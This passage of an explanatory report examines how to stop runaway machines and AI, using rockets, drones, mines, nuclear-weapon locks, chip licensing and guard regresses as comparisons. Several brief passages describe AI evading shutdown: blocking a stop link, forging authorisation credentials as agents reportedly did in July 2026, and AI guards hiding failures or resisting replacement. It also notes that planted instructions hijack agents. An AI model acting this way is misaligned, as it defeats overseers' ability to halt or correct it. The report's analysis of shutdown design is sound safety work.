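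The method may also become less effective as agents improve. Criminals hijack agents by planting instructions in web pages, so developers are trying to build agents that ignore instructions from strangers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a text-based switch would have to work despite those defences. An agent that has learned to ignore a criminal's planted instructions may also ignore a planted order to stop.

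## Stopping one's own drones, rockets and mines

An owner can stop a runaway drone or rocket without relying on it to obey commands by breaking it, either with a device fitted on board before launch or with a separate force, such as a fighter aircraft or a radio jammer. Most of the machines described below contained no AI, but armed forces and space agencies have been trying to stop such machines for decades.

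An onboard disabling device doesn't have to chase the vehicle, but a fire or a hard knock could damage both. A fighter aircraft shares almost nothing with the runaway vehicle and can go after one that nobody prepared in advance, but it has to arrive in time and hit its target without hurting people below.

### Rocket flight termination

A large rocket carries hundreds of tonnes of propellant and can turn towards a town within seconds of a steering fault. US launch operators therefore fit a flight termination system, which destroys the rocket or cuts its thrust early enough for the wreckage to fall on empty sea or land.

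In the traditional design, a safety officer on the ground tracks the rocket and sends a coded radio command if it crosses a limit that engineers drew before the flight. Receivers on the rocket pick up the command and set off charges that cut open the tanks. The receivers come in pairs and have their own antennas and batteries, so they still work if the rocket loses power or its guidance fails. The code makes it hard for a stray or hostile signal to destroy a healthy rocket. When the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, its two boosters flew on out of control. The equipment on them still worked, so the safety officer was able to destroy them by radio about 37 seconds later.

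This design works only while ground crews can track the rocket and reach it by radio. Newer rockets carry an automatic unit that compares their position and speed with limits loaded before launch, and fires the charges itself if the rocket exceeds them. SpaceX's Falcon 9 began relying on one in February 2017. An automatic unit has no command link to lose, reacts faster than a person and works beyond the range of ground stations. But nobody can overrule it if the rocket does something the rules don't cover.

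The unit also needs its own navigation sensors. If it relied on the rocket's guidance computer for position data, one error in that computer could both send the rocket off course and prevent the unit from detecting the deviation.

For the most dangerous launches, US regulations require the system for stopping the rocket to have a design reliability of 0.999 with 95% confidence. That corresponds to the border between safety integrity levels 2 and 3. Showing this by tests alone would require destroying about 3,000 rockets, which is impractical, so engineers rely on design rules, analysis and tests of the parts.

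### Starship's slow break-up

On April 20, 2023, SpaceX launched the first full test flight of its Starship rocket from Boca Chica, Texas. The rocket strayed from its expected path and the automatic unit issued a destruct command, but Starship kept flying. A letter to SpaceX from the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2023), mentions "an unexpected delay" before the vehicle broke up but doesn't give its length. *Termination shock* (O'Callaghan, 2023) puts the delay at about 40 seconds, and Fortune (2023) at nearly a minute. Both figures come from SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk.

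In terms of the five steps of a stop, the unit detected the trouble, decided and sent the command, but the action did not take effect in time. Anyone who checked only that the command was sent would have recorded a success.

This was a failure on demand if the rocket needed to break up sooner. Engineers set flight limits assuming that the wreckage will start to fall soon after the command. A rocket travelling at 1,000 km an hour covers about 11 km in 40 seconds, which could take it well past the limit. Starship broke up over the Gulf of Mexico, but O'Callaghan calls the case a rare example of a termination system not doing its job adequately, and warns that such a failure could endanger people on the ground.

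SpaceX's investigation listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the termination system, and the company says it has since upgraded it. Testing only the electronics would presumably not have found the problem, because they gave the right command. AI operators can make the same mistake, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when it missed one version of its research model.

### Safeguard, a separate unit for drones

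NASA's Safeguard is roughly the small-drone equivalent of a rocket's automatic termination unit. *SAFEGUARD*, by Dill, Young and Hayhurst, describes a unit that monitors a drone and enforces rules set before the flight, such as which areas it must stay inside or avoid and how fast and high it may fly. A follow-up by Young, Dill and colleagues, also titled *SAFEGUARD*, gives examples of rules small drones must follow, including not flying above 400 feet or within five miles of a commercial airport.

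Many autopilots check these limits themselves, but the fault that makes an autopilot fly into a forbidden area might also keep it from detecting the violation. According to Tech Briefs, Safeguard is physically and logically separate from the autopilot and everything else on board, and it can work without relying solely on GPS. It represents each boundary as a polygon, and NASA has formally verified (mathematically proved correct) the algorithms that check whether a boundary is valid and how close the drone is to it. The proof doesn't help if someone draws the boundary in the wrong place. Verification is feasible because the unit does so little. An autopilot, let alone an AI that plans its own route, would be much harder to verify.

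NASA describes a test in which Safeguard made a drone stop operating immediately. The drone fell into a net the researchers had set up and was damaged but possibly repairable.

A falling drone keeps moving forward, so a unit like this has to act before the drone reaches the boundary. Suppose that a drone is flying at 20 metres a second at a height of 120 metres, which is close to the 400-foot limit. If we ignore air resistance, it takes

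√(2 × 120 / 9.8) ≈ 4.9 seconds

to fall, and it travels about 99 metres forward in that time. The unit must therefore cut the power about 100 metres before the edge. In a field 300 metres wide, that leaves a strip of only 100 metres where the drone can fly towards either edge at full speed and height. A wider margin would protect the neighbours better, for instance against wind, but would also cut off more flights that were about to turn back. Those would be unwanted trips.

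Cutting a drone's power so that it falls is reasonably safe over an empty field, but not over a busy street. Later NASA tests dealt with flights over cities. Ancel (2024) describes safety functions that run independently of the autopilot, assess risk during the flight and carry out a contingency plan, either automatically or through the pilot. These functions can respond more appropriately than a unit that only cuts the power, but their greater complexity makes it harder to show that they will always work correctly.

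A unit that enforces flight limits does not check what the drone is being used for. If an AI flew a drone into a person inside the permitted area, below the height limit and at a legal speed, the drone would not have broken any of the unit's rules.

### Fighters sent after their own side's aircraft

On August 16, 1956, the US Navy launched an old Hellcat fighter from Point Mugu, California, as a radio-controlled target for a missile test. The plane stopped responding to commands and, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Flightdeck Friday*, turned away from the open ocean and headed for Los Angeles. The Navy asked the Air Force for help, and two F-89D Scorpion interceptors took off to shoot the Hellcat down.

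The Scorpions had no guns. Each carried 104 small unguided rockets and a system that aimed and fired them automatically. The Hellcat was turning almost constantly, so the crews chose the mode for attacking in a turn, but the rockets would not fire. The X-Hunters, who research old aircraft crashes, attribute this to a design fault. Both jets had the same fault, so the second could not back up the first. This was a common-mode failure like the one at Salem.

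The crews switched to firing by hand, but the Air Force had removed their gun sights a month earlier because pilots with an automatic system did not seem to need them. They fired all 208 rockets, and every one missed. The rockets started brush fires that took 500 firefighters two days to control, and one fire came within about 100 yards of an explosives plant. Fragments went through two houses in Palmdale and burst the tyre of a passing car, but nobody was hurt. The Hellcat ran out of fuel and crashed in the desert eight miles east of Palmdale's airport.

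The two accounts disagree about whether the wreck burned, but agree on the main events. The attempt to stop the drone did far more damage than the drone did, but the decision may still have been sound, because nobody could have known that the Hellcat would come down in an empty place. The incident shows that a force kept for other purposes may be poorly suited to stopping one's own drone. The Air Force had equipped the Scorpions to fire masses of rockets into formations of Soviet bombers, not to hit one small aircraft over a populated area.

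The US Air Force had more success on September 13, 2009, when it stopped an armed MQ-9 Reaper drone over Afghanistan after its operators lost control of it. The Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* says the drone was on course to leave Afghan airspace when a manned aircraft "took proactive measures" to bring it down in a remote part of the north. The drone hit a mountain, and no civilian injuries were reported. Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* identifies the aircraft as an F-15E fighter, which used a Sidewinder missile. A spokesman told the magazine that the order to shoot came only after every attempt to regain control had failed.

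The missile may not have ended the flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* cites a New York Times report, based on leaked military files, that the missile destroyed the Reaper's engine and its controller then regained the link at the last minute and steered it into the mountain. If this is right, the missile ensured that the drone would come down, and the controller used the ordinary controls to choose where.

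Both aircraft were easier targets because neither was trying to escape. The widely repeated story of an AI drone that attacked its own operator was a thought experiment, but an AI flying a drone in combat may well have learned to dodge missiles, and it could also dodge one fired by its own side.

The number of drones is a bigger obstacle. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *Defining Autonomy* that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. An air force can send a fighter after one errant Reaper drone, but it can't send one after every drone that shares a software fault.

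### Mines that must stop working by themselves

Nobody can order a landmine to stop once it is laid, so international law requires some mines to carry two disabling mechanisms. The rules are in *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), mines scattered by aircraft, artillery or missiles must be able both to destroy themselves and to deactivate themselves.

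A self-destruct mechanism blows the mine up after a set time. Self-deactivation disables the mine by using up a part it needs, such as a battery. Under the protocol's Technical Annex, at most 10% of anti-personnel mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With self-deactivation as a back-up, at most one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

The annex doesn't give a separate figure for the back-up, but we can work it out. Suppose self-destruction fails in exactly 10% of mines and the back-up fails independently with probability q. The share of mines that still work is then 0.1 × q. To keep that share to no more than 0.001, q must be at most 0.01, so the back-up can fail at most a tenth as often as self-destruction.

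The result changes a great deal if the two failures are not independent, for example if the same defect also disables the back-up in a tenth of the mines that fail to self-destruct.

| Design | Mines still working after 120 days, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Self-destruction only | 1,000 |
| With a back-up that fails independently, one time in 100 | 10 |
| With the same back-up, if a tenth of self-destruct failures also disable it | about 109 |

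In the last row, the shared defect leaves 100 mines working, and the back-up fails independently in about nine of the other 900. The total, about 109, is almost eleven times what the annex allows. To meet the limit, a manufacturer has to keep shared defects below 1% of self-destruct failures, however good the back-up is otherwise.

If a mine's fuse and its self-destruct mechanism run on the same battery, a flat battery disables both. The failure is therefore harmless, as it is when an AI loses a power supply that it shares with its disabling system.

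It is still hard to confirm that a mine no longer works. Of 10,000 mines that barely meet the standard, about 1,000 remain unexploded after 30 days, and no more than ten should still work by day 120. Deminers cannot tell which ones work by looking, so they have to treat every unexploded mine as live. The protocol makes whoever controls the territory responsible for clearing it. More than 160 countries went further and joined a separate treaty that bans anti-personnel mines altogether, although several have since withdrawn.

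### What US policy requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires such weapons to complete an attack within the time and area their commander intended. If a weapon can't do that, it must break off the attack or get further input from its operator. The directive also requires clear procedures for operators to switch the weapon's functions on and off.

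The directive also applies the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI to weapons. One of them is that AI should be "governable", which includes the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This requires a means of stopping the weapon but doesn't require that means to be independent, so a deactivate command that the weapon's own software processes could arguably satisfy the wording.

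The directive doesn't cover everything that could run out of control either. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that the current version still exempted autonomous cyber capabilities. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, said that other policies already governed them. The exemption would probably cover a hunter/killer AI, although Vermeer's main doubt about such software is whether people could control it.

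On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. According to CSIS, the memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. The deadline was September 3, but no new version seems to have appeared by early December.

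CSIS wants the update to cover the software that selects targets and directs many drones at once, as well as the drones themselves. Safeguard-like units on a hundred drones could keep each one inside its limits, but the software directing them could still send them to the wrong targets within those limits.

### Drones that need no radio link

Armed forces are buying many more counter-drone weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports on a November Pentagon memo meant to shorten the approval process for them. Some of these weapons jam the radio signals a drone depends on, while others physically damage it.

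Jamming works because most drones depend on a link to a human pilot, which CSIS describes as the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems. If an enemy cuts that link, most of them fall out of the sky or drift off course. The Hellcat and the Reaper were dangerous because they drifted, so jamming one's own drone could increase the danger unless the drone lands or stops when it loses its signal.

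Jamming the control link does nothing to a drone that doesn't use one. CSIS thinks nobody has yet fielded a fully autonomous drone, but that Russia has come closest with its V2U. A fully autonomous drone would navigate without GPS and find its own target, so a jammer would have little to interfere with. The remaining option would be physical force, which carries the risks of missing and of falling debris, as happened with the Scorpions.

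Enemy jamming is a good reason to build drones that need no incoming signal, but such drones also can't receive their owner's order to stop. The owner could add a protected receiver just for that order, as on a rocket. An enemy who captured the code could then bring down the whole fleet. A similar fear is one argument against fitting nuclear missiles with a means of destroying them after launch. A unit like Safeguard avoids this risk because it needs no incoming signal, but it can enforce only the limits loaded before take-off.

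A force could in principle use counter-drone weapons to disable its own drones, but there seems to be no public description of anyone keeping them for that purpose. The Pentagon memo is about buying and fielding such weapons faster, and the two American cases involved ordinary fighters that happened to be available. To rely on counter-drone weapons in this way, a force would need to station them where its own drones fly and test them against the same model of drone.

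## Permission to run and orders to stop in nuclear weapons and AI chips

Anyone who wants to stop a machine remotely has to decide what it should do if their signals stop getting through. An AI that runs until it receives an order to stop will keep running if the connection fails. One that needs permission to run will halt, because it has to keep receiving valid authorisations.

Each of Salem's trip breakers had two coils, one that tripped the breaker when it lost current and one that tripped it when it received current. A cut wire would have shut the reactor down through the first coil and done nothing through the second. Engineers often prefer to trip on a loss of power because broken wires and dead batteries are common. But that was the mechanism that stuck at Salem, so even a machine that needs permission to run can't stop unless some part works.

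Requiring permission to run makes failures to stop rarer but needless halts more common, and relying on an order to stop does the reverse. Suppose a link is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and everything else works perfectly. If emergencies are independent of outages, a system that relies on an order to stop will fail to stop the AI in one emergency out of 100. A system that requires permission to run will stop the AI in every emergency, but it will also halt a healthy AI for about 88 hours a year.

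An AI trying to avoid shutdown would change these figures. It could defeat an order to stop by blocking the link. If it needed permission to run, blocking that permission would halt it, so it would have to forge the authorisations to keep running, much as OpenAI's agents forged administrator credentials in July.

Nuclear strategists call this trade-off the always/never dilemma, a term from the political scientist Peter Feaver. Leaders want a nuclear weapon always to work when they order its use and never to work otherwise, but any lock against unauthorised use can also block a genuine order. For an AI, "always" means staying in service while nothing is wrong, and "never" means not running once the people responsible want it stopped.

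### Locks, disablement and vetoes

The best-known lock on US nuclear weapons is the permissive action link, which requires the correct code before the warhead arms. According to War on the Rocks, a website about defence, the links are meant to keep anyone who gets hold of a weapon from detonating it. *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (Frankel, 1990), by a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, says that the United States put them on its weapons overseas only in the 1960s, when it already had 20,000 weapons.

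A permissive action link requires authorisation only once. After a crew has unlocked the weapon, nobody has to renew the authorisation, and losing contact with headquarters does not lock the weapon again. The Guillotine design, by contrast, relies on a recurring heartbeat signal.

The US Navy objected to requiring permission even once. In 1990 its nuclear weapons still relied on human procedures rather than locks that needed a code, although former defense secretaries Harold Brown and Robert McNamara had argued for adding locks. Frankel found retired submarine commanders "implacably opposed" to them. A lock would make unauthorized use less likely, but a submarine that could not receive the code would be unable to fire.

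Some US nuclear weapons also have a feature called command disable, which lets authorised people ruin essential parts of a weapon without setting it off, for example if an enemy is about to capture it. This is an order to stop, since the weapon stays usable until someone acts. It works only if the people guarding the weapon can act before they lose it.

Minuteman missiles, which the United States keeps in underground silos, add a veto. Public histories describe squadrons of 50 missiles with five launch centres. Normally two centres have to send a launch command. If only one does, a timer starts, and any other centre that considers the command improper can block it before time runs out. If none does, the launch goes ahead. The designers used an order to stop, rather than requiring permission, so that an attack that destroyed four centres would not disarm the fifth. However, this protects against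 a rogue crew only if other crews are alive and connected.

The Arms Control Association reports that the US Air Force requires many redundant safeguards in its nuclear weapons software, which make it far easier to inhibit a launch than to enable one. But all of these measures act before the missile leaves the ground.

### Destroying one's own missile in flight

US crews can destroy a stray test missile with the same kind of flight termination system used on other rockets. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's bombers and land-based missiles during the Cold War, refused to put such systems on missiles with real warheads. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser, who wrote that the command feared the Soviets might find a way to detonate all the missiles in flight. General Thomas Power, who led the command until 1964, warned that people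 with inside knowledge could use a recall or self-destruct mechanism to turn the weapon into a dud.

Frankel argued that an unauthorised launch may have been about as likely as an authorised one during the Cold War, yet governments had spent almost nothing on undoing an unauthorised launch. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to make every effort to render harmless or destroy any weapon of its own that was involved in an accident. Almost twenty years later, the United States still had no way to do this to a missile in flight. Frankel searched military and contractors' archives and found no official study of the idea.

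Frankel proposed a "destructive action link", a receiver that would destroy the missile when it got the right code. Satellites or sensors near the silos would detect the launch, and a control centre would decide whether to send the code. Only people with the authority to order a launch could decide that one was unauthorised. For an intercontinental missile, they would have only about 20 minutes.

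Confirming that the missile had been stopped would be unusually hard, because an adversary has to believe it too. The cheapest way to stop the missile would be to disarm its warhead by radio, but the target country would still see it coming and might retaliate. Frankel therefore wanted the missile destroyed in a way the other side could observe, and a hotline to announce it.

The main objection, which the Strategic Air Command had raised, was that an enemy might obtain the codes and destroy missiles launched on purpose. Frankel first considered whether an enemy could guess a code. A code of 32 binary digits has about 4.3 billion possible values. If the missile accepts no more than 100 attempts during its flight, an enemy's chance of guessing the right one is about one in 43 million. Intercepting the codes would not help an enemy much either if the owners encrypted them in transit and changed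 them regularly.

Spies were harder to rule out. Frankel suggested storing the codes in separate places, so that one spy could compromise only a small part of the arsenal, or splitting each code between several centres. If a missile needs every piece of a split code, losing one centre makes the missile impossible to stop, so Frankel suggested requiring only some of the pieces. This is the same compromise as two-out-of-three voting.

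Frankel admitted that no general principle could bring the risk of espionage to zero. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, had said that a president would want to hear there was no risk at all. So Frankel added a disable code, which leaders could send to switch off the destruct device permanently once they had irrevocably decided to go to war. An order to stop the missile would work in peacetime and during a crisis, but not in a war its own leaders had chosen.

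Frankel concluded that no scientific, cryptographic or logical reason remained for rejecting the device on grounds of national security. The argument is convincing about the risk of an enemy guessing or intercepting the codes, but less so about a flaw in the device itself. If every missile carried the same receiver, one flaw in it could expose all of them, however carefully the owners had divided the codes. The disable code would remove this danger only if it reached the missiles before the enemy struck, and leaders under attack would have to count on that.

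The United States did not adopt the proposal, and there is no public sign that it has fitted such a device to its operational missiles since. Whether the device would make leaders more careful is debatable. With 20 extra minutes, a president who had launched missiles on a warning of attack could destroy them if the warning proved false. That could prevent a war, but it could also make a president more willing to launch. Frankel acknowledged that leaders might use the device to "play chicken" with nuclear weapons, though little in the previous 40 years suggested that they would. An AI company might likewise release a riskier model because it believed it could always withdraw the model later.

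A missile that needed continuous permission in flight would suit the military even less, because an enemy could stop a whole strike by destroying the transmitters. An AI in a data centre can often be allowed to halt when the transmitter fails, so permission to run gets more attention for such systems.

### Chips that need a licence

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid "operating license". According to Scribner, versions of the technology already exist, but CNAS says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Mark Nitzberg, executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, described a stricter version to Hall in 2026. Each chip in a data centre would operate only if it received a message from "the authorities" every minute.

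The lifetime of each permission determines how long the AI can keep running through an outage, and how long it can keep running after people have decided to stop it. The last column below uses the pace of the July attack on Hugging Face, about 150 actions an hour.

| Lifetime of each permission | Longest outage the AI survives | Longest it runs after people withhold permission | Actions it could take in that time |
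|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 1 minute | 2 or 3 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour | 150 |
| 1 day | 1 day | 1 day | 3,600 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 108,000 |

A permission that expires after one minute allows the AI to be stopped quickly but requires very reliable delivery. Each chip would have to receive 525,600 messages a year. If one message in 10,000 went missing, a chip would halt about once a week, and a cluster of 10,000 chips would lose one roughly every minute. Engineers could reduce these unwanted halts by letting a chip miss two messages and halt only at the third. If messages went missing independently, a chip would then halt unnecessarily about once in two million years. But a cut cable stops every message until someone repairs it, so the chips would still halt whenever an outage lasted more than a few minutes.

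Unlike software that chases a runaway AI, licensed chips could stop its copies without anyone having to find them, because the chips would halt once their permission lapsed. However, a licence controls the chip and not the model on it, so an issuer that did not know which chips the AI was using would have to withhold permission from everyone. Copies on chips without the licensing mechanism would keep running, and CNAS says that countries would need to coordinate so that all cutting-edge AI chips have it.

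*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives mechanisms built into the hardware its lowest readiness rating, reserved for ideas that lack even working prototypes or have important parts still undefined. This is less optimistic than CNAS's view that versions exist, perhaps because a licence check that works on honest customers is much easier to build than one that resists an owner determined to defeat it.

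Barnett and colleagues gave the highest rating to data-centre controls, such as kill switches for chips and limits on the connections between them, and saw no technological hurdles to these. A company that only wants to stop its own AI therefore doesn't have to wait for new chips. It could require permission at the power supply or network switch of its own building, as long as the AI could not reach the equipment that issues the permission.

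### Nvidia's objection and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, publicly opposed built-in kill switches in August 2025. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that they would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would create single points of failure in equipment that hospitals, air-traffic controllers and many others depend on. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Nvidia's main precedent is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and the back door made users trust their systems less.

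This is much like the Strategic Air Command's fear that someone who learned one secret could stop everything at once. Some of Frankel's replies would carry over, since a chip maker could use many different keys and divide each between several holders. The disable code, which would let a country at war switch off its destruct devices for good, would not carry over, because there is no comparable moment at which an AI company could safely give up the means of stopping its AI.

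Nvidia's objection is weaker against a switch that the owner controls. Nvidia accepts optional software features, such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the user has chosen them, and a company that issued permissions to its own chips would be making a similar choice. But if every chip included the mechanism, attackers could also target it in the machines of owners who had never wanted it.

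Supporters of the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, have answered Nvidia without defending kill switches. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, says that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", and does not ban such mechanisms. The clause answers the charge that the bill would force Nvidia to build a kill switch, but it doesn't weaken Nvidia's case against operating licences.

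The Chip Security Act is meant to stop chips from being smuggled to China by checking where they are. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require that exported chips have a security mechanism, which could be as simple as periodic inspections of the buyer's site. A chip could also answer signals from servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 km from the server. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports a demonstration of this method on Nvidia's H100 chips.

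The chip industry's trade group called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do the tracking (Newsroom America, 2026, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*). Nvidia has not confirmed this. On November 30 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

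The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December 2026. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on December 3 Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal writes that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach the Chip Security Act and two others. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's chances are good. It would help officials find chips but would not enable anyone to stop them. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products, but Hall reported in mid-September that it was still in committee.

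### A hospital network that loses its connection

Imagine an AI that runs the network for a group of 30 hospitals. It assigns beds, schedules scans and passes medication orders to the wards. A storm cuts the hospitals off for six hours from the control centre that can stop the AI.

| Design | If the AI is working properly | If the AI is malfunctioning |
|---|---|---|
| Order to stop | Care goes on as usual | The control centre can't stop it, so staff at each hospital must |
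| Permission to run | The AI halts at all 30 hospitals, and staff take over by hand | The AI halts at all 30 hospitals, and staff take over by hand |

Permission to run does harm in every outage, while an order to stop does harm only if the AI malfunctions during one. If that happens in one outage out of 1,000, permission to run is the better choice only when six hours of a malfunctioning AI would do more than 1,000 times as much harm as six hours without it. That is hard to believe for bed assignments but more plausible for medication orders, because a wrong dose given to thousands of patients could kill many of them, whereas nurses can work from paper charts for an evening.

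The calculation changes if the AI might cause the outage itself. If one outage in 20 were caused by an AI trying to avoid being stopped, permission to run would be better whenever the malfunction did more than 20 times as much harm as the halt.

Where the hospitals put the control also matters, because Nvidia's chips are in CT and MRI scanners as well as in data centres. If a licensing rule covered the scanners' chips, a lost connection could halt the scanners along with the AI, at a time when doctors already had less information than usual.

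The hospitals could use different designs for different tasks. The AI could keep displaying records and assigning beds until someone ordered it to stop, but it would need a fresh permission to change a medication order. Each hospital could also issue its own permissions from a small unit on the premises, with a separate cable and no connection to the AI's accounts. A storm outside would then not interrupt the permissions, and staff could stop the AI by switching the unit off. If each unit broke down once in ten years, the group would have about three unwanted trips a year, each at a single hospital.

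## Who checks the disabling system

The small units that would issue permissions to the hospitals' AI can fail too. A broken unit might halt an AI that is working properly, or keep issuing permissions after staff had tried to withdraw them. The hospitals could install a second device to monitor the first, but the second could also fail. Philosophers call this kind of problem a regress, because each device added as a check needs a check of its own.

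The argument for AI is that an AI that may fail needs a guard, and that the guard can stop the AI only if it matches it in some respect, such as intelligence, speed or access to the same computers. Anything that matches the AI may fail in the same way, so the guard needs its own guard, and so does each guard after that. By this argument, no number of guards is enough.

A disabling system that can only stop things is usually much less dangerous than the AI, so it needs less checking than the argument assumes. If it fails, it does no harm unless the AI needs stopping at the time. Suppose the AI needs stopping once in ten years and the disabling system fails one time in 1,000 when it is needed. The AI would then keep running in an emergency about once in 10,000 years, and many organisations would accept that risk without adding a second system to check the first.

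A safeguard can also cause harm itself. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* describes an accident at the Fermi reactor in which a safety device broke off and blocked the flow of coolant to the core. More capable safeguards need more checking. Hunter/killer AI is the extreme case, since Vermeer warns that people could lose control of it too.

A guard that matches the AI's ability may fail in the same way, but only if it also resembles the AI in whatever went wrong. This is a real worry when the guard is a second AI, because language models make correlated errors. A breaker makes no judgements, so it can't share the AI's mistaken ones. How far the regress goes therefore depends mostly on how much of the AI's ability the guard needs.

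### Stopping is easier than doing

A passenger who can't drive a train can still pull the emergency brake, but recognising trouble can be harder. The passenger can notice smoke without knowing anything about railways, but would need to know a good deal about them to notice that the train had passed a red signal.

*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes the same regress in aircraft engineering. Every backup needs a mechanism to activate it when needed. If an airliner's engine fails, for example, an electronic supervisor detects the failure, cuts off the fuel, adjusts the rudder and makes up for the missing thrust. Manufacturers can't give every supervisor a backup, because something would then have to supervise the backups. Downer quotes a 1993 report for the US aviation regulator, which concluded that some of these mechanisms "just have to work correctly". Engineers hope to make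 supervisors reliable by keeping them simpler than the equipment they manage. Downer warns that supervisors tend to grow complex anyway, and that laboratory tests can't prove extreme reliability even for a simple one.

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, made simplicity the basis of a design called the Simplex architecture. Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* illustrates it with two programs that sort a list. One is fast but hard to prove correct. The other, bubble sort, is slow, but a programmer can prove that it always works. Sha runs the fast program first and passes its output to bubble sort, which reads through the list once if it is already in order and corrects it if the fast program has made a mistake. The fast program is only allowed to rearrange the list, so it can't lose an item.

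A complex controller, which could be an AI, steers the machine as long as a simple, verified controller could still bring the machine back to safety. A small piece of decision logic checks this many times a second and switches to the simple controller while it can still recover the machine. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controls have a simpler backup based on the well-tried control rules of the older 747.

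Suppose an AI drives a car at 20 metres a second and the simple controller can slow it by 5 metres a second every second. Stopping takes

20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

so the simple controller must take over at least 40 metres before an obstacle. But if the decision logic checks only every tenth of a second, the AI might accelerate between checks. If the car can gain 3 metres a second every second, it could be going 20.3 metres a second and be two metres further on by the next check. The switch must then happen about 43 metres before the obstacle. The designers don't have to predict what the AI will do or understand why. They only need to know the worst it could do in a tenth of a second, so the guard can be far less intelligent than the AI.

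This fails if there is no known safe state to return to. A stationary car is fairly safe on a quiet street but not in the fast lane of a motorway. For an AI that assigns hospital beds, there may be no simple controller that can do the job even badly, so staff would have to take over.

Simplex also fails without a reliable trigger. A sensor can measure the distance to an obstacle, but not whether legal advice is honest or a program contains a hidden flaw. A guard that could detect these problems would need to understand law or programming nearly as well as the AI. The argument from simplicity therefore works well for carrying out an order to stop, but it often fails for detecting the trouble.

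### Guards who watch one another

Hurwicz (2007) takes up Juvenal's question in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, his Nobel lecture in economics. An endless line of guards is impossible, but Hurwicz points out that guards can check one another in a circle. The first guard protects the treasure and checks on the third, the second checks on the first, and the third checks on the second. Three guards are then enough, provided that being watched makes a guard behave honestly.

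Three guards watching each other in a circle can protect a treasure only if each can see what the next one is doing, has the power to act on it, and wants to. Hurwicz considers rules successfully enforced when breaking them is less attractive than following them. If a guard could take a $10,000 bribe but would lose a job worth $50,000 if caught, the chance of being caught has to be above one in five to deter them. The arrangement also fails if all three guards agree to share the treasure.

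Hurwicz offers other ways to end the regress. Some people, whom he calls "intervenors", are honest enough to follow the rules and have enough power or standing to make lower-level guards follow them. Voters can act as the top level of guards by removing officials who tolerate corruption. Self-interest can also motivate people to enforce the rules. In one of Hurwicz's examples, agency staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials set up a sting operation that led to arrests and advanced their own careers. Some physical devices need no human guard, such as spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. Hurwicz calls such devices perhaps the least important of these answers, but they may be the most important for AI because they do not depend on what anyone wants.

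Incentives are the weak point when the guards are AIs. An elected official fears losing office, but an AI guard may not care whether its owner replaces it. If it did care, it would have a reason to hide its failures or resist being shut down, which would make the guard itself a risk.

People or a separate system should check the disabling system for faults, rather than the deployed AI itself. A company might want to use the deployed AI because it is good at finding faults, but this would give the AI knowledge of the disabling system and perhaps influence over it, so the system would no longer be independent.

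### When more guards mean less security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warns that this could make the facilities less secure. One of the extra guards could be a traitor, and having more guards can make the others less careful and encourage managers to take more risks.

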